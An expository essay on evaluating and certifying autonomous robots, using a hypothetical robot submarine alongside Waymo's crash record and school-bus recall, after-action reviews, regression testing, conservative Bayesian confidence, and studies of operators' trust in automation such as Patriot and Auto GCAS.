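### Correcting the simulator with real trials

A biased simulator can still save some real trials. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run a small number of trials both in simulation and on the robot, and use the difference to correct a much larger set of simulations:

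estimated real score = average simulated score + average of (real − simulated) over the paired trials

Suppose a robot succeeds in 90 per cent of 2,000 simulated trials. In 60 paired trials, it succeeds 88 per cent of the time in simulation and 80 per cent in reality, a gap of 8 percentage points. Subtracting this gap from 90 per cent gives an estimated real-world success rate of 82 per cent. The method also gives a range around this estimate that is valid even with few trials, as long as the engineers choose the paired trials at random from the conditions of interest.

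The number of real trials that simulation can save depends on how well the simulator predicts individual trials. For a policy trained to put a tomato on a plate and then tested with other objects, the correlation between paired real and simulated trials was 0.72, and simulation saved more than 25 per cent of the real trials. For another policy, with a correlation of 0.59, it saved just over 20 per cent. When Badithela and colleagues left out that policy's most difficult starting position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and simulation saved no real trials.

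The researchers also tried adding up to 50,000 simulations. The range stopped narrowing after about 5,000, at a width set by the differences between the paired trials. This is the same limit that α imposes on the failure rate, but here they measured it instead of assuming it.

### Two hundred and seventy-one million miles

Driverless cars are a clear example of how much testing it takes to show a low failure rate without relying on simulation. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, calculated in *Driving to Safety* how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they were involved in no more deaths per mile than human drivers. Human drivers in the United States were then involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so by the 3/n rule the cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show this with 95 per cent confidence.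 A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would have needed 12.5 years.

Waymo, a sister company of Google, has almost covered that distance. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. But RAND's figure assumes no deaths. Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. RAND's calculation counts deaths whoever is at fault, and a single death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. Waymo added 50 million miles in its latest quarter, so at that rate it could reach 435 million in about ten months if nobody else died. Clubic reports that Waymo still has too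 few miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so the record provides more evidence about them. Waymo calculates that its cars have 0.42 injury crashes per million kilometres, compared with 2.34 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82 per cent. The human figure includes a 32 per cent correction for crashes that drivers don't report to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about three-quarters.

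These are the company's own calculations, but an independent study supports them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's injury crashes were 81 per cent less frequent.

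Waymo's crash record is strong evidence for the streets it covers. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* notes that Waymo's comparison leaves out motorways and doesn't account for the time of day, and that the cities have almost no snow. The record also averages across cities with different results. In Austin, the IIHS found a crash rate 4 per cent higher than that of human drivers. In May 2026, Waymo paused its motorway service in several cities to improve how its cars handle construction sites, a problem that a low crash rate on city streets could not have ruled out.

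Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports two further criticisms. David Harkey, president of the IIHS, considers the current data collection system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, says that summary figures can understate unusual cases and minor incidents. Waymo has been collecting these miles since 2019, so they also cover many versions of its software.

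Waymo reached this total with about 4,000 cars that carry paying passengers. No navy has that many robot submarines to send on routine missions, so the people who certify a submarine will depend more on simulation than a car company does, even though they have fewer real missions to check the simulation against.

### What regulators accept

Regulators accept simulation as part of the evidence if the developer can show that the simulator is credible. EU Regulation 2022/1426, on approving fully automated vehicles, allows manufacturers to use simulated tests alongside track and road tests. Assessors examine what the simulator can do, how accurately it reproduces measured data and whether its data and algorithms are sound. They also consider what training its users need and whether the simulator suits the conditions in which the vehicle will operate. The manufacturer has to compare simulated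 results with physical tests, justify the accuracy it requires and describe the remaining uncertainty.

American law is stricter about major weapons, which need operational testing before full production. An assessment based only on computer modelling or simulation does not count as that testing. A navy could use 30,000 simulated missions to decide which sea trials to run, but it would still have to run sea trials.

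Figueiredo and colleagues suggest a sequence in which live trials gradually replace the simulation and help to validate it. They describe it for an unmanned aircraft that flies with crewed ones:

1. Everything is simulated.
2. Real aircraft supply live data to the robot's software, which is still on the ground.
3. The robot flies, but the other aircraft are simulated.
4. The robot and the other aircraft fly in separate airspace, and engineers compare the robot with a simulated copy of it.
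5. Engineers reduce the separation as their confidence grows.

For the submarine, the third step would let engineers simulate a crewed vessel by feeding in false sonar data while the submarine manoeuvres in open water. This would test its turns and decisions without risk of collision. It would not test whether the sonar can detect a ship, because the engineers would be supplying the sonar data. Testing that would require the later approaches by a test vessel.

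Comparing the simulator with real trials is a fair test only if the simulator could fail it. Before each sea trial, the submarine's engineers should write down the simulator's predictions, such as the detection range and the closest approach, and how large an error they would accept. Otherwise they could adjust the simulator to match that trial without learning how well it predicts the next one.

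## After-action review and tests that accumulate

When the submarine returns from a two-day mission, its operator can see whether a sample is aboard, but not how close the submarine came to other vessels or why it turned when it did. An after-action review compares what the operator ordered with what happened and explains any difference. Reviewers can question a sailor, but for a robot they have only the data its software saved, so its designers have to decide before launch what to record.

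### What the record has to contain

In a 2021 data strategy, Brutzman and colleagues proposed archiving a robot's mission orders with its track, its sensor records and details of how it collected those records. They argued that without such an archive, every experiment, real or simulated, is "unrepeatable, transient".

Orders and results are easiest to compare if both use the same terms. If the log records goals, outcomes and constraints in the vocabulary of the naval group's command language, a query can list every moment when the submarine was within 1,000 metres of a vessel while under orders to stay farther away. The query has to check the current goal, because the submarine may come closer to a vessel during recovery than during sampling. Another query could find every point where the submarine's next goal differed from the one in its orders.

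The Naval Postgraduate School already runs its queries on mission orders automatically and logs every response. A reviewer can compare the log with an earlier one to see whether a revision to the orders accidentally changed an answer, but not whether the earlier answer was right. Sensor logs are less uniform than orders, so the School converts them using the Data Format Description Language, a standard for describing file layouts, to let software read and replay data from different robots.

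NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) is a useful checklist for after-action review records. In this letter, the US road safety regulator asked Waymo to account for driverless cars that had passed stopped school buses.

| NHTSA's request | Equivalent for the submarine | What it helps a reviewer establish |
|---|---|---|
| Software version, precise enough to identify each update | Version of every program and learned component | Whether a later update has already removed the fault |
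| Video from at least 30 seconds before the violation to at least 30 seconds after it | Raw sonar data | Whether the sonar registered the vessel |
| The car's planned path and its predictions of how others would move | The agent's beliefs and planned course | Why the submarine turned late |
| All contact with remote assistants | Messages received at the surface | Whether a person contributed to the error |
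| Number of stopped school buses each car had encountered | Number of vessels encountered, from an independent source | How often the failure happens |

Raw sonar data take up a lot of space, so designers may be tempted to save them only when the software reports a vessel. Reviewers would then have no data on the vessels it missed.

### Submarines that do not come back

When a robot is lost at sea, its log is usually lost too, so the surviving logs come mostly from missions that went well. Suppose 90 of 100 submarines return, and their logs show that two broke a 1,000-metre depth limit, a rate of 2.2 per cent. The rate for all 100 missions could be anywhere from 2 per cent, if none of the ten lost submarines broke the limit, to 12 per cent, if all of them did. Reviewers who cannot find out whether the lost submarines broke the limit should report that range, and a cautious authority would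 use the higher figure.

More surviving logs would not correct this bias, because a collision in heavy traffic can destroy the log of the mission that reviewers most need to study. The submarine could instead send a summary whenever it surfaces, or carry a small buoy that floats free with a copy of the log. If the submarine were lost, at most an hour of data would be missing with hourly reports, but two days of data could be missing under the open-sea licence.

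### A pass at 800 metres

Suppose the submarine's log shows that a ship passed 800 metres away while the submarine was hovering to take its sample. The review might go as follows:

1. **Check the orders.** The 1,000-metre constraint was in force during sampling, so this was a breach.
2. **Establish what happened.** The positions the ship broadcast by radio confirm the distance. They also show that it was heading straight for the submarine at 10 metres per second.
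3. **Find where things went wrong.** The submarine's top speed is a fifth of the ship's, so a pass at 800 metres means that it began its escape when the ship was 4,000 metres away. But the ship appears in the raw sonar data from 5,500 metres. The sonar had worked, and the submarine had lost 150 seconds.
4. **Explain the delay.** To avoid false alarms, the software reports a vessel only after six sonar sweeps in a row have picked it up. The sweeps are 30 seconds apart, so the sixth comes 150 seconds after the first.
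5. **Look for other cases.** The team searches its archive for encounters with the same delay, including those in which the ship happened to turn away in time.
6. **Limit the certificate.** Until the team has corrected the fault, the authority restricts the submarine to waters without fast ships.

The team changes the software to report a vessel after two sweeps, then replays the recorded sonar data through both versions. The old version again reports the ship at 4,000 metres, which supports the diagnosis. The new one reports it at 5,200 metres, early enough for the submarine to keep 1,040 metres away.

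The replay can test when the software reports the ship, but not how far away the ship would have passed. Once the new version turns the submarine, the sonar would receive different data from those recorded while the submarine hovered. So the team has to simulate the rest of the encounter, and the result is subject to the simulation gap.

### Unit, integration and regression tests

The team can turn the incident into two tests. A unit test checks a single component, in this case the detector. It plays the recording to the detector and requires it to report the ship before the ship is within 5,000 metres, so the old version fails and the new one passes. An integration test checks the components together by running all the submarine's software in a simulator, and requires the submarine to stay at least 1,000 metres from the ship. The team needs both, because a detector and a route planner that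 each pass their own tests may still be too slow together.

Either test becomes a regression test when the team reruns it after every later change. If someone raises the number of sweeps again a year later to reduce false alarms, the test will fail before the submarine sails.

Grimm, Hartzog and Smart (2017), in *An Education Model of Reasonable and Good-Faith Effort for Autonomous Systems*, propose that developers declare their tests and the input data. The data define the conditions in which the developers have tested the robot and expect people to use it. The aim is to provide evidence that the developers took care. In a negligence case, a court weighs a foreseeable risk against the burden of preventing it, and declared tests record which risks the developers foresaw.

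Their example is a robot that patrols a factory and raises an alarm if it finds an intruder. The buyer lists the things the robot must recognise, and the developer has to explain how its sensors will recognise each one. "Equipment", for instance, means anything a knee-high laser detects that isn't a wall. The developer must also disclose that the laser has trouble with tall, thin objects and bright daylight. The buyer can then change the factory or ask for a second laser. The exercise also exposes a gap in the robot's instructions. The robot has to confront anyone it detects, so it would confront the same person repeatedly until somebody added an instruction to keep track of people.

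For the submarine, a declaration would help reviewers most if the developers made it before the trials. If every declared recording began with a ship at least 7,000 metres away, an examiner could point out that even the six-sweep rule would pass, because the submarine would still react at 5,500 metres. But a careful developer can be wrong, and Grimm and colleagues say that their framework is meant to document effort rather than ensure correct behaviour. A developer who chooses the inputs can also choose easy ones, so the authority should be able to add its own.

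### Whether more tests make a better robot

Developers accumulate tests by adding one for every failure, so that the same failure cannot return unnoticed. Grimm and colleagues propose that developers share their test sets and add new failures as they find them, much as the standards for cribs and car seats grow with experience. This works better than relying on engineers' memories, but it doesn't guarantee that each version of the robot will improve on the last.

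The two-sweep fix passes its test without removing the fault. The submarine's orders require it to detect vessels within 5,000 metres, so it may not detect every ship at 5,500. If the sonar first picks up a ship at 5,000 metres, the second sweep comes when the ship is at 4,700, and the ship passes within 940 metres of the submarine. A better test would vary the distance of first detection and the ship's speed and bearing. The software could pass by starting the escape after the first sweep and using later sweeps to confirm the vessel. That would cause more false alarms, so the suite would also need recordings of empty water in which the submarine must finish taking its sample. Otherwise, software that treated all noise as ships could pass every test.

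Developers may also fit the software to the tests without meaning to, if they keep adjusting it until the known recordings pass. An authority could detect this by publishing half of the recordings and keeping the rest private. If a new version passes 99 per cent of the published tests but only 90 per cent of comparable private ones, much of its apparent improvement probably comes from fitting to the published tests. A perfect score on 500 regression tests does not put an upper limit on the failure rate at sea, because the tests are drawn from past failures and are not a random sample.

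Retraining a learned detector can improve its average performance while making it worse in particular cases. Suppose the old detector misses 10 vessels in 1,000 recordings and the retrained one misses 6. If 4 of those 6 are vessels that the old detector found, the update has removed 8 errors and introduced 4. If those 4 are all wooden fishing boats, the submarine has become less safe in a fishing area. A report on the update should therefore list every test that the detector used to pass and now fails, as well as the overall score.

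In 2022, Brutzman and Blais wrote that one of several fundamental challenges is assembling test suites that remain useful throughout a robot's life. They also warned that people too easily draw broad conclusions from what they already know how to measure.

### How much of a clean record carries over

Suppose the team has corrected the software properly, and the submarine has since had 2,900 encounters without a breach. The team then changes the route planner. Those encounters are still relevant to the new version because of what it has in common with the old one, but counting all of them would assume that the change did no harm.

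Conservative Bayesian inference offers a defensible position between these extremes. Ordinary Bayesian inference starts with a probability for every possible failure rate, which engineers can rarely justify in detail. With the conservative method, engineers specify only the few probabilities they can justify and assume the worst about the rest.

Suppose that before the trial, proofs and reviews justified an 80 per cent probability that the old version had no fault that could cause a breach. The authority requires no more than one breach in 1,000 encounters. For the other 20 per cent, the worst assumption is a breach rate just above that limit. A lower rate would meet the requirement, and a higher one would be more likely to show up in the trial. As in the licensing example, software at the limit has about a 5.5 per cent chance of a clean record over 2,900 encounters. After the trial, the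 probability that the old version meets the requirement is therefore at least:

0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.055) ≈ 98.6 per cent

That leaves a doubt of 1.4 per cent about the old version. If engineers think there is a 10 per cent chance that the change did harm, the total doubt about the new version is at most 11.4 per cent, so the probability that it meets the requirement is at least 88.6 per cent. A longer record for the old version could raise this minimum to 90 per cent but no further, because that record contains no evidence about the change.

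The table uses the same pessimistic assumption for the new version, that a fault would make it breach the limit just over once in 1,000 encounters.

| Probability that the change did no harm | Confidence in the new version at first | Further clean encounters needed to return to 98.6 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 99 per cent | 97.6 per cent | About 560 |
| 90 per cent | 88.6 per cent | About 2,230 |
| 50 per cent | 48.6 per cent | About 4,340 |

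At 90 per cent, the new version needs about three-quarters as many encounters as the original trial, but at 50 per cent it needs more than the original. In that case, the authority might as well treat the submarine as a new robot.

The result depends heavily on the first column, so engineers need evidence for the figure they choose there. If 3 of the team's last 50 updates introduced a fault, 99 per cent would be hard to defend. Engineers could justify a higher figure by rerunning a proof on the changed program, or by showing that an unchanged monitor still enforces the constraint. The figure should usually be lower for a retrained neural network, because retraining may change its response to any input.

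### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles when a software update introduced a fault in how they responded to stopped school buses. Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars already had a feature to stop them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release of 20 August 2025, widely deployed in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. A car waiting for a school bus could then wrongly judge that it was in the way and drive on before the stop arm had gone in. The older feature had not caused this before the update. Tests of the new predictions alone might not have revealed the fault, because it arose from the interaction between the predictions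 and the older feature.

*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (NHTSA, 2025) describes a Waymo car in Atlanta that stopped for a school bus, then drove around the front of it, close to students who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after a media report about the incident. It noted that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week and said there had probably been similar incidents.

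The Atlanta incident prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to check video from its buses. It found violations that none of its drivers had reported, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. Nineteen of them happened between 19 August and 14 November, according to the station's earlier report, *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*.

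Waymo's engineers had already identified the cause in October, and the company installed a fix across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. Austin ISD complained in its letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), that five of the 19 violations had happened after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. In one of them, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the streets at the start and end of the school day. These five violations are weak evidence against the fix, because some cars still had the old software on 14 November. Reviewers would need to know each car's software version to determine whether the fix had failed.

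Later violations are stronger evidence. On 1 December, a Waymo car passed a bus that had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. On 10 December, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the fix. Earlier that month, the district had provided seven buses for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars. Its transport director said two or three more violations followed, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin* reports that one was on 19 December, but that Waymo said its performance had improved materially since the update.

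NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal accident investigators, describes a violation on 12 January 2026. The car stopped for the bus and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The investigators had not yet determined the probable cause. To cover this sequence, a regression test would have to include the remote assistant as well as the driving software.

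School Transportation News reports 24 violations in Austin by mid-January, while Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reports 23. That makes four or five violations in the two months after the fix, a period that included the Christmas holidays, compared with about 1.5 a week before. The fix probably helped, but outsiders cannot calculate a failure rate without knowing how many stopped buses the cars encountered. Waymo says only that its cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week nationwide.

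The August release may not explain every case. Waymo links 12 citations to it, but Austin alone had counted 19 violations by mid-November. Blad reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025, a period that began before the release.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA announced that it was examining whether the fix had worked, in an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Only four or five of the first 24 incidents in Austin happened after that point, so NHTSA is presumably counting later incidents or ones in other places. It also wants to identify what caused the incidents, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

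Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and police can issue a citation only if a camera or a witness records the violation. Waymo could make a stronger case by publishing the number of stopped buses its cars encountered with each software version and letting school districts check the count against their own video.

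## Whether operators' trust follows the robot's record

Reviews and tests can keep a robot's record accurate, but the record prevents accidents only if it affects what operators do. An operator who has seen the submarine return fifty times may send it into water where it often fails, while another who remembers one bad mission may leave it ashore when it would have succeeded.

### Performance, process and purpose

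*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. It distinguishes this attitude from reliance, which is a behaviour. An operator may trust the submarine but have no time to prepare it, or distrust it and launch it because nothing else is available. Trust measured by questionnaire can therefore differ from reliance measured by launch logs.

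Lee and See group the grounds for trust under three headings. Performance is what the machine does, including its record so far. Process is how it works and whether that suits the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it as intended. For the submarine, these would be its mission results, the rules in its software and the duties it was built for.

Trust that depends on only one of these grounds can be fragile. An operator who knows only that the submarine has succeeded fifty times cannot interpret its first failure. If the operator also knows that the software waits for six sonar sweeps before reporting a vessel, they can see that the problem is with fast ships and keep trusting the submarine where there are none.

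Lee and See's examples of overtrust include the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who didn't intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in paper mills made the opposite mistake when they rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. *Distrust of Automation* (2017), a presentation from the Australian Society of Air Safety Investigators (ASASI), discusses reluctance to use automation in connection with a Black Hawk helicopter accident that killed seven US Marines and four Louisiana Guardsmen.

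A personality test may be a poor way to screen out operators who trust too readily. Lee and See describe a study in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation caught 53.4 per cent of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant, while the others caught 18.7 per cent. They suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the machine's performance, but say this needs more research.

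### Clear water and murky water

Suppose the submarine finds its sampling site with a camera. It has completed 171 of 180 missions in clear water (95 per cent) and 12 of 20 in murky water (60 per cent), so its average over all 200 is 91.5 per cent. Although that average is correct, an operator who relies on it overtrusts the submarine by 31.5 percentage points in murky water and undertrusts it by 3.5 points in clear water.

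The error matters when it changes a decision. If a failed mission loses four times as much as a successful one gains, the submarine is worth sending only when its chance of success is above 80 per cent. Its average success rate is above that threshold, so an operator who relied on the average would send it out in any water. But its success rate in murky water is below the threshold, so it should stay ashore in those conditions.

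Operators may take a long time to correct this mistake through personal experience. If one mission in ten takes place in murky water, only 4 per cent of all missions are failures in murky water. After 20 missions, about 44 per cent of operators (0.96²⁰) would never have seen the submarine fail in murky water, where it is least reliable.

The archive is much more informative. If the submarine really succeeded 91.5 per cent of the time in murky water, it would fail eight or more missions in only about one in 7,400 series of 20 missions. Anyone who sorted the missions by water clarity would see the problem at once, provided someone had recorded it.

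Lee and See use the term specificity for how closely trust follows such differences. If an operator's trust has high temporal specificity, it would fall when a storm stirs up mud and rise again when the water clears. With high functional specificity, the operator would trust the submarine's navigation while doubting its camera.

Experienced operators can base their trust in each robot on its own record. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* describes an experiment in which fighter pilots told reliable drones from an unreliable one in the same group. The researchers found no sign that a bad experience with one drone reduced the pilots' trust in the others, but the unreliable drone significantly increased their mental workload. An operator who has to judge many robots separately under many conditions may not have enough attention to do so, and may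 rely on an average judgement instead.

### Following a robot through smoke

Some people rely on a robot even after seeing it do badly. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), by Paul Robinette and four colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology, reports an experiment with 26 people in a mock fire.

Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes an experiment with 26 volunteers. A hidden researcher steered a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" as it led each volunteer to a conference room. For half of them, the robot performed badly on the way, for example by entering the wrong room and circling twice. While the volunteer completed a survey behind a closed door, the team filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The volunteer opened the door to find the robot, now brightly lit, pointing towards an exit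 at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the doorway the volunteer had come in by.

All 26 followed the robot, including the 13 who had just seen it perform badly. In some further small trials, an experimenter told volunteers that the robot had broken down, and in other trials the robot pointed to a dark room blocked by furniture. Of the 42 people in all the trials, 37 followed the robot's directions, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit, according to R&D World. People decided against following the robot only when it made an error during the emergency itself, and some still followed it then.

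Chance is unlikely to explain the result. If 13 out of 13 people follow a robot that has performed badly, we can be 95 per cent confident that at least 79 per cent of similar people would do so in the same situation. It is less clear why they followed. Robinette's team suspected that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* (2016) lists other possibilities that the researchers raised. The volunteers, most of them students, may have sensed that they were in no danger, followed out of politeness or assumed that the experiment required it. The robot had also eventually reached the conference room, so someone who had watched it circle could reasonably have thought it was slow but not lost.

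The same laboratory got nearly the opposite result in a computer simulation. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) recruited people online to escape virtual mazes. Before each of two rounds, participants chose whether to use a robot guide. A good guide could reach the exit within 30 seconds. One kind of bad guide took a roundabout route of about 90 seconds, and the other stopped in a corner with no exit in sight. Reported trust fell by 53 per cent when the robot performed badly.

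In the maze, participants' reported trust also correlated with their decision to use the robot, at 0.745. If half of them had reported trusting the robot and half had used it, their reports and decisions would have agreed in about 87 per cent of cases.

The gap between simulation and reality therefore seems to affect trust too. People in a computer simulation gave up on a bad robot guide, but people in a real smoky corridor followed one. An authority that tested its operators only in simulated missions might wrongly conclude that they would respond sensibly to a robot's failures under pressure. An operator who has a day to study the submarine's log is in a better position than someone in a burning building, but a rushed launch would remove much of that advantage.

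### Fighter pilots and ground collision avoidance

Auto GCAS takes over when an F-16 is about to hit the ground. Pilots trusted it too little at first, but their trust grew. According to an ASASI presentation, they initially resisted the system fiercely, although it could save their lives and had been in development since at least 1983. By May 2017 it had four confirmed saves. According to the presentation, trust grew because of extensive interviews and surveys of pilots, the system's visibility, a transparent design and repeated revision.

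*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2016), a case study of the engineers and test pilots involved, reports that the pilots trusted the system because it seldom activated unnecessarily, flew manoeuvres they recognised and had proved reliable during their training.

Researchers then studied the system in service, planning visits to F-16 bases in the United States, Italy and South Korea and sending out a large survey, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*. In *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) report the first year of interviews and conclude that pilots generally trusted the system appropriately. Pilots kept a healthy scepticism, blamed faults on hardware, and trusted the system more because it performed reliably and saved lives.

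This is the most encouraging evidence that operators' trust can follow a record. But interviews measure reported trust, and judging whether that trust is appropriate requires knowing how reliable the system is, which a count of saves cannot establish. If operators blamed the hardware for a failure caused by software, their trust would stay high when it ought to fall.

Pilots also rarely have to decide whether to rely on Auto GCAS, because it works in the background and acts by itself. Overtrust would more likely show in how they fly. Ho and colleagues found that a display cue that lets pilots anticipate an activation might change how they fly in operations. A pilot who used the cue to judge how low he could fly would be relying on the system in a way its designers never intended.

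Wang and six colleagues (2025) studied trust over a longer period, reviewing data from more than 200 hours of test flights made between 2021 and 2023 with an aircraft that can fly with or without a pilot. They used three existing models to interpret how trust rose and fell. Because the review covers normal autonomous flight, it is better suited to explaining how trust builds than how people react to a serious failure.

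### The Patriot shootings of 2003

US Army Patriot crews operated an approved air-defence system with a good record against the threat it was mainly deployed to stop. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March 2003, killing both crew members, and a US Navy Hornet on 2 April, killing its pilot.

The British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, concluded that the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria for that classification were broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have. The Tornado's identification equipment was not responding, probably because of a power failure. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, but had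 given them little practice in recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

In 2005, a Defense Science Board task force called Patriot's performance against ballistic missiles a substantial success. The batteries had engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended. But the system operated largely automatically, and the Army had trained operators to trust its software. The task force wanted operators to have more oversight and control. It also noted that coalition aircraft had flown 41,000 sorties, so even a very rare error could bring down a friendly aircraft.

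A system's overall accuracy can badly mislead its crew. Suppose a system encounters nine missiles and 41,000 friendly sorties, and it identifies every missile correctly but mistakes ten of the sorties for missiles. It is right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Yet when it raises an alarm, the target is more likely to be a friendly aircraft than a missile, and the crew could not learn this from a record of nine successful engagements.

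The crews were following their training, and wrongly doubting a real missile could have killed them within a minute, so it would be unfair to blame the shootings on gullibility. The findings are better evidence about the organisation, which approved the system for one threat and then taught people to trust all its classifications equally. A certificate for the submarine could have the same effect if its operators learned only that it was "certified".

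### What changes trust, and what improves decisions

The value of increasing people's trust in a robot depends on how often they then rely on it when it will succeed and decline to when it will fail. A trust questionnaire will show any increase in trust as progress, even if these decisions don't improve. Suppose operators consider 100 missions, half in clear water and half in murky water, and should send the submarine only on the clear ones. The following figures are invented.

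| What the operators see | Sent in clear water | Sent in murky water | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No certificate | 35 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 50 of 100 |
| A seal marked "certified" | 45 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 50 of 100 |
| A certificate limited to clear water | 45 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 85 of 100 |

The seal would increase launches by more than a quarter without improving decisions overall. Researchers who compared only the first two rows and asked operators how much they trusted the submarine would report a success.

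The words on the Georgia Tech robot were this kind of label, since they described its purpose but not its reliability. Every volunteer saw them, so the experiment cannot separate their effect from that of the smoke, the lights or the robot itself. Robinette wondered whether parents would leave a baby with a machine whose sign read "child-care robot", and said that researchers didn't know why people do or don't trust machines. A proper test of a certificate would need at least the three groups in the table, with missions both inside and outside the certificate's limits.

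An explanation can also make people trust a robot more without making the robot more reliable. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) put people in a simulated emergency where a robot directed them one way while a crowd moved another. People were more likely to follow the robot when it explained itself, which saves lives if the robot is right and the crowd is wrong. Suppose an explanation raises the share of people who follow from 60 to 80 per cent, whether or not the robot is right. If the robot is right 95 per cent of the time, then on average 19 more people in 100 follow correct directions and one more follows wrong ones. If it is right 60 per cent of the time, 12 more follow correct directions and eight more follow wrong ones.

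An explanation improves decisions only if it helps people tell good advice from bad. "I detected no vessels" doesn't help an operator do this, but adding that the camera could see for two metres might. Sparrow and colleagues warn that badly designed explanations can hinder understanding and worsen decisions, and that more information can overload an operator who already has a lot to process.

Trust can also recover without any change in the robot. Wagner (2016) reports tests with 319 people in a simulated office evacuation, in which a robot made a mistake and then apologised, promised to do better or gave people extra reasons to trust it. Each message could repair trust if the robot gave it when it next asked the person to follow it, but not if it gave it immediately after the mistake. The messages worked by persuasion, since an apology is poor evidence that the next route will be right.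 For the submarine, a message about a past failure should come just before the next launch decision, when operators seem most likely to act on it, and should give the cause, the correction and the results of tests since.

The robot could instead state how confident it is. The Christian Science Monitor quotes the evacuation researchers' conclusion that robots in dangerous situations must either work perfectly or "clearly indicate when they are malfunctioning". But a submarine that reported 91.5 per cent confidence before every mission would be correct on average and still not help the operator decide when to sail. It would have to report about 95 per cent in clear water and 60 per cent in murky water, which would require measuring how murky the water is. If silt on the lens made clear water look murky, the operator would cancel a mission that would probably have succeeded. If a fault made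 murky water look clear, the submarine would report about 95 per cent confidence in a mission with a 40 per cent chance of failure.

Training operators with the robot might do more than any message, because they could see where it fails. The F-16 test pilots gained trust this way. Sparrow and colleagues recommend teaching operators the logic behind the system, the principles of its displays and the conditions it works in, though they noted in 2018 that training for trust had received little attention. They also cite evidence that people can get used to an error if the machine repeats it predictably. The Patriot findings suggest that the exercises should also include murky water, false alarms and a mission that the operator ought to cancel, because half a day of exercises in which the submarine always succeeds would teach operators to expect success.

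### What an officer's approval covers

Brutzman proposes that an officer should be able to review mission orders and say "yes I understand and approve this human-robot mission". If the officer can't, the orders are probably ill-defined and need more work. The rule is sound because it keeps people from launching a robot on a plan that nobody understands.

In Lee and See's terms, the officer has learned about process and purpose: he knows which goal follows each outcome and why the mission exists. He has learned very little about performance, because the orders don't show how often the camera finds the sampling site in murky water. In Brutzman's alternative wording, the officer may instead say that he understands the mission and that his own team could carry it out. A team of divers might well be able to, but they would use their own eyes and hands, so their ability doesn't show how well the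 robot would perform.

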